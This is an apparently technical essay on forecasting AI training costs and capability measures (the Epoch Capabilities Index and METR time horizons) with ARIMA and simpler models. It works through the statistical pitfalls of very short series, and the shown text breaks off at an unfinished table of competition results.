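# Forecasting AI Training Costs and Capabilities from Short, Non-Stationary Time Series

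## What is being forecast, and why the data are difficult

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity from its own past values. In artificial intelligence, the quantities of most interest are the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable, or most expensive, of its day) and what the model can do. Forecasters usually plot past models by release date, fit a line, and extend it by one to three years.

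ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the best-known standard statistical tool for this kind of forecasting. It is a family of models that predict the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors, and software can pick a model from the family automatically. Textbook uses of ARIMA, such as forecasting monthly sales or quarterly GDP, often have a hundred or more evenly spaced observations. There have not been a hundred record-setting AI models, and the frontier series described below have only seven to eighteen points.

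### Training cost and compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes a table of what large models cost to train. Each data point is one model, with its publication date, an estimate of the computation used to train it (in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps) and a cost in 2023 dollars. Epoch counts only the share of the computing cluster's cost that falls in the training period. About half of the spending is on processors and the rest is on other hardware and energy, with salaries excluded.

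The table covers 59 models from September 2016 to July 2025. Costs do not rise with every release. OpenAI spent an estimated $4 million on OpenAI Five, which played a video game, in December 2019, and an estimated $2 million on the language model GPT-3 five months later. Only seven of the 59 models set a new cost record, at $200,000, $600,000, $4 million, $5 million, $40 million, $50 million and $500 million. These figures are rounded, so the actual increase from $40 million to $50 million could be anywhere from zero to $20 million. Thirteen models set compute records, and only four of those also set cost records. Google's FLAN and NAVER's HyperCLOVA appeared a week apart in September 2021, and FLAN used ten times the compute at half the estimated cost.

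The table's evidence on recent spending depends on its last row. The next entry after August 2024 is xAI's Grok 4, eleven months later, at ten times the previous record cost. Without that row, the frontier ends at $50 million in July 2024.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability has no natural unit. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

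score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%. An algorithm then fits C, D and α to all the observed scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The benchmarks can still be placed on a common scale because they have models in common.

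Adding the same number to every C and every D doesn't change the predictions, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary. The published index lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no error range for either, evidently because these two values fix the scale. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and provides curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores.

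Each data point is one model's index value with a 90% interval around it. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, eighteen models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, scored higher than every earlier model. The latest is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch prefers to split the frontier in two, with ten records for ordinary models and thirteen for reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer). The split gives 23 records instead of 18 because five ordinary models beat all earlier ordinary models when a reasoning model had already scored higher.

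### METR's time horizon

The third series has a unit everyone understands, namely time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps it up to date. METR gives a model a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with several attempts at each. It also has an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled human. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve behind each point:

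probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how fast the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks. Both t and h measure human working time, and the AI itself usually takes much less.

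Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds and that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours. The original series had 33 models, 17 of them record-setters. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it remeasured only 14 models, 11 of them record-setters, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fills in the three oldest points from the old suite. METR has added models since, but it warns readers not to treat its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5, whose Pro version set an ECI record in April 2026, still had no time horizon in early September.

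### Why this is not like sales or GDP

AI data points arrive when companies release models, rather than at regular intervals like monthly sales figures. On the ECI frontier, the longest gap between records was 352 days, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and the shortest was 16 days, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3. The timing may also depend on how well a model performs, since a company can hold it back until it beats the competition.

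Because the frontier series keeps only records, it is a running maximum and can never fall. A model that happened to do well on the tests gets in, while an equally good model that happened to do badly stays out, so frontier values should lean somewhat high. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous ECI record by 0.8 points, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6 and so is not on the frontier. If its estimate had been one point higher, the series would have nineteen data points and end a month and a half later.

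The errors are larger still for time horizons, especially for the most capable models. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12, and quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that a single task more or less could have moved the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which leaves little data to bound its horizon from above. Results on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR credited Opus 4.6 with success on every task under 15 minutes, a better result than its real one, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks, so removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, but changed most other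 models' horizons by 5 to 10%.

The human completion times are also uncertain. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

AI data differ from other revised series, such as GDP, because the measure itself changes, and these changes can alter the trend of the whole series. With the new task suite, METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering old estimates and raising new ones shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided another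 update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new chart includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The ECI changes for a similar reason. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks, up from 38 in the original paper, and because the method fits all models and benchmarks jointly, a new benchmark can shift an old model's score.

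*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may only rank models, in which case the rate of progress depends on the scale chosen. This is a problem for the ECI but not for training cost, which has a natural unit in dollars. Time horizons fall in between, since minutes are a real unit but equal multiples need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the *logarithm* of the time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so a linear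 rise in the score and an exponential rise in the time horizon may describe the same progress.

### Putting releases on a calendar

ARIMA needs values at equal intervals, so using it requires first building a regular series, usually by picking a set of dates and recording the best value so far at each one. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, publishes METR's estimates as a monthly running maximum. Epoch and METR fit their trends with straight lines, which can use the release dates as they are.

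Take the eighteen ECI records and read off the running maximum at the end of each calendar quarter, from March 2023 to June 2026. That gives 14 values and 13 steps. Now shift the grid by one month, so that the quarters end in April, July, October and January. These are the last six steps on each grid, in ECI points:

| Calendar quarters: step to end of | Change | Shifted quarters: step to end of | Change |
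|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | +1.96 | April 2025 | +4.39 |
| June 2025 | +2.88 | July 2025 | +0.45 |
| September 2025 | +2.49 | October 2025 | +2.78 |
| December 2025 | +5.07 | January 2026 | +4.78 |
| March 2026 | +3.48 | April 2026 | +6.64 |
| June 2026 | +3.93 | July 2026 | +0.77 |

An analyst using the shifted grid in May 2026 would have seen steps of 0.45, 2.78, 4.78 and 6.64, and might well have announced an acceleration. Three months later, the same analyst would have seen progress nearly stop. The same models plotted on the calendar grid show a bumpy but unremarkable climb.

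A finer grid does not help. Monthly readings turn the eighteen records into 40 observations, but 22 of the 39 steps between them are zero. Yearly readings at the end of December leave two steps, 16.5 points and then 12.4, which look like a slowdown. Drawing straight lines between the records would remove the zeros, but it would fill in 2023 with information that only arrived in 2024. A test on past data would then let the forecast use information from after the date it was supposedly made.

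### The vocabulary, with numbers

Cost and time horizon grow by multiplication, so their charts use a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The distance from 1 hour to 2 is the same as from 8 to 16, and constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, called a log-linear trend. The slope of this line can also be expressed as a doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training large models grows 2.4-fold a year, which means it doubles every ln 2 / ln 2.4 = 0.79 years, or nine and a half months.

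A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation (how strongly each value resembles the ones before it) stay the same over time. The numbers 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 could come from a stationary series, while 4, 6, 8, 10 look like a series whose mean keeps moving, as do all the frontier series here. The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The four ECI records from February to June 2024 were 126.51, 127.61, 128.80 and 130.00. Their differences, 1.10, 1.19 and 1.20, look stable, but the next difference was 6.64.

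Whether differencing is the right remedy depends on whether surprises fade or persist. Suppose a model lands 5 points above the trend. If the series returns to a fixed line and loses half of any deviation each quarter, the gap will be 2.5 points after one quarter and 1.25 after two, and will continue shrinking toward zero. If the series has a unit root, the 5-point gain is permanent and later changes build on it. The two assumptions give different forecasts from the first quarter ahead, and the uncertainty of the unit-root forecast keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

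The simplest unit-root model with growth is the random walk with drift, in which the next value equals the last value plus the average step (the drift) plus noise. For the quarterly ECI, the drift is (162.48 − 126.19)/13 = 2.79 points, so the forecast for one quarter after June 2026 is 165.3. This average depends only on the first and last values, and both grids above give 2.79.

ARIMA(p,d,q) generalises this. The series goes through d rounds of differencing, and the model predicts the result from its last p values and the last q forecast errors:

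w_t = c + φ_1 w_(t−1) + … + φ_p w_(t−p) + e_t + θ_1 e_(t−1) + … + θ_q e_(t−q)

where w is the differenced series, e the errors, c a constant, and φ and θ the weights that the fitting procedure estimates. ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant is the random walk with drift. ARIMA(1,1,0) lets the last step influence the next one. Give it a weight of 0.5 (picked here for illustration) and an average step of 2.79, and on the calendar grid, where the last step was 3.93, it predicts a next step of 3.36. On the shifted grid the last step was 0.77, and the prediction falls to 1.78. One extra parameter and the choice of calendar has got into the forecast. An error term works similarly: with θ_1 at −0.4, a last forecast that was 2 points too low takes 0.8 off the next step.

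A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a series changes permanently. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 has one after its fourth value, where the slope rises from 1 to 2, a slope ratio of 2. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports such a break in the ECI with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. None of the models above can predict a break, and an average taken across one doesn't describe the data before or after it.

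Readers of AI charts most often miss the last distinction, between a confidence interval for a trend, which is about the average, and a forecast interval, which is about the next actual value. On the calendar grid, the 13 quarterly steps have a standard deviation of 2.29 points. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 90% confidence interval for the average step would be 1.7 to 3.9 points, and the 90% forecast interval for the next step would be −1.4 to 7.0. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the forecast interval would stay wide because individual steps would still vary. The forecast interval also includes negative steps, which are impossible because a running maximum cannot fall, and this suggests that a normal distribution fits these steps badly.

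### How far ahead, and with what error?

Epoch AI constructs its forecast interval carefully. It refits the reasoning-model trend to 500 resampled versions of the index to account for error in the scores and the slope, then adds the scatter of individual models around the line. From data ending in June 2026, the trend reaches 170.0 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4. The forecast looks less than seven months ahead, yet the interval is ten points wide, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the fitted rate of 14 points a year. Until the second week of September 2026, the interval's lower edge is also below the record Claude Fable 5 had already set, which the next record-setter must beat. The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight and that the index keeps its present scale.

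Measurements of the time horizon are uncertain even before any forecasting. The interval for one model runs from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in mid-2026. For training cost, the last record in Epoch's table dates from July 2025, so estimating the record at the end of 2026 means forecasting almost eighteen months ahead from seven points, the last of which is ten times the one before. Whether ARIMA or any simpler method is useful for series like these depends first on how reliable its estimates are with so few points.

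## What statistical theory says about ARIMA on a handful of points

People often ask Rob Hyndman, the statistician behind the best-known automatic ARIMA software, how many data points a time-series model needs. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, gives no single number because the answer depends on how noisy the data are and how many parameters the model has. Some textbooks give 30 observations as the minimum for ARIMA, but Hyndman sees no justification for that figure. Ordinary fitting works whenever there are more observations than parameters, he writes, though the resulting model may still forecast badly.

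Seven points are enough for the software to return a model, a forecast and an interval, and nothing in the output will look unusual. The problem lies in the choices the software makes to produce that output.

### How auto.arima picks a model

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, published the algorithm behind auto.arima, a function in the statistical language R. They had in mind businesses that need monthly forecasts for a thousand product lines and may employ nobody trained in time-series models. Leaving out the parts for seasonal data, the algorithm works like this:

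1. Choose d. Run a test for a unit root on the series. If the result is significant, difference the series and test again, and stop at the first insignificant result.
2. Fit four starting models: ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1). Each includes a constant unless d is 2. Keep the one with the best score.
3. Try its neighbours, which have p or q (or both) one higher or lower, or which add or drop the constant. Move to any neighbour with a better score, and stop when there isn't one.
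4. Throw out any model that the fitting routine struggles with, or whose coefficients put it on the edge of instability.

The score in the 2008 paper was Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC), which favors a close fit and penalizes each parameter. *ARIMA modelling in R* describes the current default, which uses the small-sample version, AICc, and allows at most two rounds of differencing.

The algorithm needs a separate test for d because AIC scores for different values of d are not comparable. AIC measures how well a model fits the differenced data, and each round of differencing changes that data.

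### Choosing d

The first step uses the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. The older Dickey-Fuller test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series has a unit root. A null hypothesis is rejected only when the evidence against it is strong, which is rare with little data, so each test tends not to reject its own. Hyndman and Khandakar chose KPSS to err towards fewer differences. They argue that too much differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, though they cite the econometrician Hendry, who disagrees.

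To see how this works on AI data, take the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of each half-year, from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table:

| End of | Frontier ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 126.19 | |
| December 2023 | 126.19 | 0.00 |
| June 2024 | 130.00 | 3.81 |
| December 2024 | 142.67 | 12.67 |
| June 2025 | 147.51 | 4.84 |
| December 2025 | 155.07 | 7.56 |
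| June 2026 | 162.48 | 7.41 |

Some of these values differ by up to about half a point in other editions, which changes the average step by less than 0.1.

The KPSS statistic comes from subtracting the mean from every value and keeping a running total S of what is left:

KPSS = (S_1² + S_2² + … + S_n²) / (n² × σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the series. If the series hovers around its mean, the deviations cancel and the running total stays small. If it spends a long time below the mean and then a long time above, the total grows large. Above 0.463, the test rejects stationarity at the 5% level. The seven ECI values score 0.70, so the algorithm differences them. The six steps score 0.22, so it stops there, with d = 1.

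The test has ruled out only a flat line. A noiseless, straight, rising line of n points scores (n² + 1)/(10n), which for seven points is 0.71, almost exactly the ECI's score. For four points the score is 0.43, which is too low to reject flatness even though the line rises steadily. The ECI is clearly rising, but the open question is whether it has a unit root or a fixed trend line, and rejecting flatness doesn't help answer that.

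Versions of the tests that allow for a trend don't settle whether the series is stationary around a fixed trend line or has a unit root. The KPSS version, whose null hypothesis is the fixed line, gives 0.11, which is below the critical value of 0.146, so it doesn't reject that hypothesis. The Dickey-Fuller version gives −3.34. Rejecting a unit root would require a value below −3.60 with 25 observations, and lower still with six, so this test doesn't reject its null hypothesis either.

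The Dickey-Fuller result shows how weak unit-root tests are on short series. The test estimates the fraction of a deviation from the trend that carries over into the next half-year, which would be 1 if the series had a unit root. The estimate is −0.05, or practically none, yet the test still can't exclude 1.

Even the choice of d = 1 is fragile. The same eighteen record-setting models can give every value of d that the software allows (0, 1 or 2), depending on which of two reasonable calendars is used and on one setting of the KPSS test. The test has an optional correction for autocorrelation, and the analyst or the software's default determines how many lags it covers. With one lag, the score of the seven ECI values falls from 0.70 to 0.44, so the test no longer rejects stationarity and d is 0. Without the correction, but with the frontier read at the end of each calendar quarter, the 13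 quarterly changes score 0.52, which calls for a second difference, so d is 2. A change in slope can produce this result even without a unit root.

### What AICc charges for a parameter

With d settled, the search compares models by

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

L is the likelihood, the probability the fitted model gives to the data it was fitted to, so a better fit makes −2 log L smaller. K is the number of parameters, including the constant and the noise variance, and n is the number of values left after differencing. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score.

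Hyndman and Khandakar's example on 55 years of American electricity generation shows how gentle the correction normally is. Their chosen model, ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift, has K = 6, and the extra term raises its score from 578.7 to 580.5. On short series, the extra term takes over. These are the total penalties, 2K plus the correction:

| K | 7 points (n = 6) | 14 points (n = 13) | 30 points (n = 29) |
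|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| 5 | undefined | 18.6 | 12.6 |

A random walk with drift has K = 2, the drift and the variance. Adding one autoregressive or error term raises K to 3. With 30 points, the new term is worth adding only if it removes at least about 8% of the variance that the simpler model leaves unexplained. The threshold rises to 23% with 14 points and 81% with seven. With seven points, a fourth parameter would need to remove 99% of the variance left after the third. At that length, the formula divides by zero at K = 5, and at K = 6 the denominator is negative, so the penalty becomes a large bonus. One of the algorithm's starting models, ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant, has K = 6, so software has to exclude it for a series this short.

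On the six ECI steps, a random walk without drift scores 43.7, a random walk with drift scores 41.3, and a random walk with drift and one autoregressive term scores 51.3. Lower is better, so the random walk with drift easily beats the version with the autoregressive term. But this result is very weak evidence about whether AI progress has momentum (big steps tending to follow big steps), because with six steps almost no realistic amount of momentum could have overcome the ten-point penalty for the extra term.

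Still, the harsh penalty is sensible. In *Forecasting and auto.arima issue*, a post to a mailing list for R users, someone with 13 monthly values had chosen ARIMA(9,3,17) because it had the lowest AIC, though they suspected something was wrong. That model has 26 coefficients for the ten values left after differencing three times. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) explains that such fits generally disappoint because the process behind real data changes over time, so the model that best describes the past won't necessarily forecast well.

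Hyndman tried auto.arima on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a forecasting contest. It chose models with no coefficients for 32 series, one coefficient for 95, and two or three for 17. A later textbook account, *Forecasting very short time series*, repeats the exercise on the same series and reports 54 with no coefficients and 73 with one. In both versions, 127 of the 144 series got at most one coefficient, which is strong evidence that auto.arima tends to choose very simple models for series this short. The later version has 22 more series with no coefficients, probably because the software was revised in between.

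### Biased coefficients and near-ties

Even if the data support an autoregressive term, its estimated weight tends to be too low when there are few points. The estimate measures how each step's deviation from the average relates to the previous step's deviation, and the average comes from the same few steps. Deviations from their own average must sum to zero, so one high step forces the others to be lower on balance, which creates some negative correlation even if the steps are unrelated. A standard approximation for the bias is −(1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true weight and n is the number of steps. If half of each surprise in growth carried over to the next step (φ = 0.5), the estimate would average about 0.41 with 29 steps, 0.31 with 13, and 0.08 with six, although the approximation is rough for so few steps. The estimate from the half-yearly ECI steps is −0.10, which is compatible with either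 no momentum or a good deal of it.

A model that misses momentum gives forecast intervals that are too narrow, because surprises that reinforce each other add up to more than independent ones, which partly cancel. With φ at 0.5, the long-run interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for independent steps of the same size.

The 13 quarterly ECI steps have the opposite problem. Their correlation from one quarter to the next is 0.55, and AICc now finds an autoregressive term worth having. Keeping d at 1, three candidates compare as follows:

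| Model | AICc | Forecast for June 2027 | Forecast for June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive steps, no drift (φ = 0.83) | 59.8 | 172.6 | 179.6 |
| Autoregressive steps with drift (φ = 0.60) | 60.8 | 174.7 | 196.1 |
| Random walk with drift | 62.6 | 173.7 | 196.0 |

Analysts usually treat a gap of less than about two AICc points as no real preference, and the top two models here are one point apart. Their forecasts for June 2027 are close, but by June 2029 they differ by more than 16 index points because the top-ranked model has no drift. Its forecast growth each quarter is 83% of the previous quarter's, so the index never exceeds 182. An automatic procedure would report only this model, so a one-point difference in AICc would lead its user to expect AI capabilities to level off soon.

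The momentum is doubtful. The first four quarterly steps, from a period when the frontier barely moved, are 0, 0, 0 and 0.32. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.55 to 0.08. The apparent tendency for big steps to follow big steps mostly reflects one slow stretch followed by one fast stretch.

Near-ties between ARIMA specifications are also common outside AI data. Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026), in *MetaARIMA*, observe that many specifications forecast a given series about equally well, so the best is often indistinguishable from several others. They also warn that AICc, which is computed from the data used for fitting, may not reflect accuracy on new data. Their method first narrows the candidates using results from thousands of other series.

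Another approach is to give each model a probability instead of selecting one. Naik and Handley (2025), in *Nested Sampling for ARIMA Model Selection in Astronomical Time-Series Analysis*, calculate each model's Bayesian evidence, which is its likelihood averaged over a prior distribution for its parameters. Needless parameters spread the prior over many values that fit badly, which lowers the average. Nearly tied models get similar probabilities, but with six steps those probabilities would depend heavily on the prior, so two analysts with different priors could get quite different results.

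Software computes the standard forecast interval as if the chosen p, d and q had been known in advance. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) measures the effect by simulation. When the models were given the correct orders, their intervals contained the true values only slightly less often than the nominal 80% and 95%. When auto.arima had to find the orders itself, coverage was noticeably worse, and the shortfall grew with the forecast horizon. The post suggests that the main cause is a wrong amount of differencing. The test conditions were favorable, since an ARIMA process generated the data and continued unchanged through the test period.

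### A worked forecast

Theory and AICc both favour the random walk with drift for the half-yearly series. The six steps average 6.05 points, with a standard deviation s of 4.27. June 2027 is two steps after June 2026, so the forecast is 162.48 + 2 × 6.05 = 174.6.

There are two sources of error. Each future step will differ from the average by some random amount, and over h steps these shocks add up to a variance of h × s². The average itself is also uncertain, since it comes from only n steps. Its variance is s²/n, and the forecast uses it h times over, which contributes h² × s²/n. Together:

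forecast variance = s² × (h + h²/n)

With h = 2 and n = 6, the variance is 18.2 × 2.67 = 48.6, and its square root is 6.97. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, because s is also an estimate from six numbers. The interval is 174.6 ± 17.9, or 157 to 192.

Treating the drift and s as known exactly would give an interval of 163 to 186, about a third narrower. The difference grows with the horizon. At h = n, here three years, uncertainty about the drift contributes as much variance as all future shocks combined.

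An interval from 157 to 192 is not very useful as a forecast. The upper end would require 30 points of progress in a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures since the first reasoning models. The lower end is more than five points below Claude Fable 5's record, which is impossible because a record cannot fall. The interval includes such values because the model assumes normally distributed shocks.

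The data violate other assumptions as well. The ARIMA model assumes one drift for the whole period, but the first two steps average 1.9 points and the last four average 8.1. Refitting on those four alone moves the forecast to 179. The ARIMA model also treats each score as exact, but GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the errors were independent from one AI model to the next, they would account for about a fifth of s². A score that is too high makes the step before it too large and the step after it too small, which looks like a real tendency for large gains to be followed by small ones.

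Besides using later information, interpolating between records can understate how much a series varies when many values are missing, especially near its end. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, who built Google's automatic forecasting system, point out in *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) that interpolated values are smoother than real ones. An analyst could turn seven half-yearly values into 37 monthly ones and get a much narrower forecast interval without adding any data.

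### What each value of d implies for the future

Because the tests can't determine d, the table compares three models fitted to the same seven half-yearly values to show what depends on it. The first is a straight line with independent noise, the second is the random walk with drift, and the third is ARIMA(0,2,0). In ARIMA(0,2,0), the step size itself follows a random walk, so the best forecast is that every future step will equal the latest one, 7.41.

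| | June 2027, with 95% interval | June 2029, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0, with a trend line | 174.3 (162 to 186) | 200.6 (184 to 217) |
| d = 1, with drift | 174.6 (157 to 192) | 198.8 (161 to 237) |
| d = 2 | 177.3 (145 to 210) | 206.9 (67 to 346) |

The central forecasts are within three points of each other for 2027 and within about eight for 2029, but the intervals differ much more. For 2029, the second interval is more than twice as wide as the first, and the third is more than eight times as wide. The third interval's lower end, 67, is roughly the score of DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a tiny programming model from 2023.

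The interval widths differ because a surprise changes each model's later forecasts by a different amount. Suppose the December 2026 value comes in five points above the forecast and the parameters are not re-estimated. With a fixed trend line (d = 0), the forecast for June 2029 doesn't move, because the model treats the surprise as noise. With a random walk (d = 1), it rises by five points. With d = 2, it rises by 30, because the surprise also adds five points to the change forecast for each later period. Future surprises contribute to the interval in the same proportions. If the parameters were known exactly, the interval would keep a constant width for d = 0, grow with the square root of the horizon for d = 1, and grow roughly with its 1.5th power for d = 2. In practice the slope is uncertain too, so the first two intervals eventually widen in proportion to the horizon.

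Hyndman and Khandakar's electricity data show the same thing on a much longer series. They fitted an ARIMA model and a form of exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, to the same 55 annual values. The two models fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 32 and 37 billion kilowatt-hours. But for ten years ahead, the 95% interval is 715 billion kilowatt-hours wide for the ARIMA model, which has one unit root, and 2,718 billion for the smoothing model, which has two. A good fit to the past did not help to choose between these intervals, even though one is nearly four times as wide as the other.

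### Checking for overfitting and instability

The standard check on a fitted ARIMA model is whether its residuals, the one-step errors it makes on the data used to fit it, are still correlated. If they are, the model has missed something. The usual tool is the Ljung-Box test, which combines the residual correlations into one number. When the test covers only neighbouring residuals, their correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to fail with 29 residuals, 0.49 with 13, and 0.63 with six. The half-yearly ECI steps, with a correlation of −0.10, pass easily, but because of the downward bias described above, steps with strong momentum would usually pass too. A pass on six points is therefore almost no evidence that the model is adequate, though a failure would deserve attention.

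Analysts also check whether residuals are normally distributed. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, note that well-behaved residuals show that a model has captured what a model of its kind can capture, but that a different kind of model might still do better, however much data is available.

Rolling-origin evaluation gets closer to what a forecaster cares about. It means going back to an earlier date, fitting the model only to the data up to then, scoring its forecast, and moving forward to repeat the exercise. On the half-yearly ECI, with at least three values to start from and a one-year horizon, there is room for three forecasts:

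| Forecast made at the end of | For the end of | Actual | Random walk with drift | Trend line | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | June 2025 | 147.5 | 133.8 | 133.2 | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.7 | 149.9 | 142.7 |
| June 2025 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 158.2 | 158.2 | 147.5 |

The average error is 6.5 points for the random walk with drift and 7.9 for the trend line. With only three overlapping forecasts, that gap is far too small to show which method is better, and most of the total error comes from one date, just before reasoning models arrived. Hyndman and Khandakar warn that there are often too few such errors for reliable conclusions, which is why they use AIC instead. The test is also slightly easier than real forecasting, because it uses today's estimates of the old scores. Every forecast in the table was too low, which hints that a single average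 growth rate lags behind the data.

A fair test has to repeat both model selection and fitting at each date. The four half-yearly values available at the end of 2024 have an uncorrected KPSS statistic of 0.35, so the algorithm would have called the series stationary. With four values, AICc is undefined at K = 3, so the algorithm could have chosen nothing more complex than a constant mean. Its forecast for December 2025 would have been 131.3, which is 11 points below the record at the end of 2024 and 24 below the actual result. An analyst who chose the random walk with drift using all seven values, and tested only that model, would miss this failure.

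Leave-one-out refitting tests directly for instability. Dropping one of the six steps and recomputing the drift gives forecasts for June 2027 that range from 171.9 (without the jump of 12.67) to 177.0 (without the initial zero). Dropping a model rather than a step changes the forecast even less, since the next-best model takes its place on the frontier. Without Claude Fable 5, the forecast falls by one point. So the random walk with drift is stable. Leave-one-out refitting is more revealing when it also repeats the choice of d and the other terms, because for this series those choices were very sensitive to the calendar and the test settings.

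The bootstrap draws from the shocks that actually occurred instead of assuming that shocks are normal. To forecast two half-years ahead, it picks two of the six observed steps at random, with replacement, adds them to the latest value, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulated record never falls, which is an improvement. But there are only 36 possible pairs of draws, each with a probability of 2.8%, so even the two most extreme pairs, two zeros and two jumps of 12.67, fall just inside a 95% interval. That interval runs from 162.5 to 187.8 and covers every outcome the method can generate. The method cannot produce a half-year gain larger than the largest of the last six. Because the simple version draws steps independently, it also loses any momentum in the series. It leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right, too. To include that, the analyst has to generate whole artificial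 histories and run the full model selection on each, which shows how often the choice of model changes.

The simplest check on an ARIMA model is to compare it with a naive forecast, provided the naive forecast is hard to beat. Garland and colleagues compared auto.arima with two very simple rules on 120 recordings of computer performance. One rule repeated the last value and the other used the average so far, and on the most complex signals these rules often did better than the more sophisticated methods. On a steadily rising series, though, repeating the last value is easy to beat. Its average error in the ECI test was 15 points, and any method that accounted for the index's upward trend would have done better. The random walk with drift is a better benchmark here. An ARIMA model with further terms has to forecast unseen data more accurately than this benchmark, and seven points allow at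 most a few such tests.

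## Tests on many short series: forecasting competitions and technology costs

The half-yearly capability index allowed only three one-year test forecasts, too few to show which method is better. Forecasting researchers avoid this problem by testing the same methods on hundreds or thousands of series, because a method that does well on one series by luck is unlikely to do so across 600.

The best-known tests of this kind are the M-competitions. The organisers publish the first part of each series, collect forecasts, and score them against the part they held back. The third and fourth rounds, M3 and M4, include yearly series, which are the closest in length to AI data.

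### Automatic ARIMA on yearly data

Cerqueira and colleagues tested several automatic methods from one software package on the yearly series of M1, M3 and a separate competition on tourism data. Each method forecast the last six years of each series. The 645 yearly series in M3 have 28 observations on average, which leaves about 22 for fitting. The M1 and tourism series leave about 19, which is still more than the 14 values in the quarterly ECI series.

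The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's average miss by the average year-to-year change in the data used for fitting. A score of 3 means the average miss was three times the average yearly change.

| Method | M1 yearly | M3 yearly | Tourism yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
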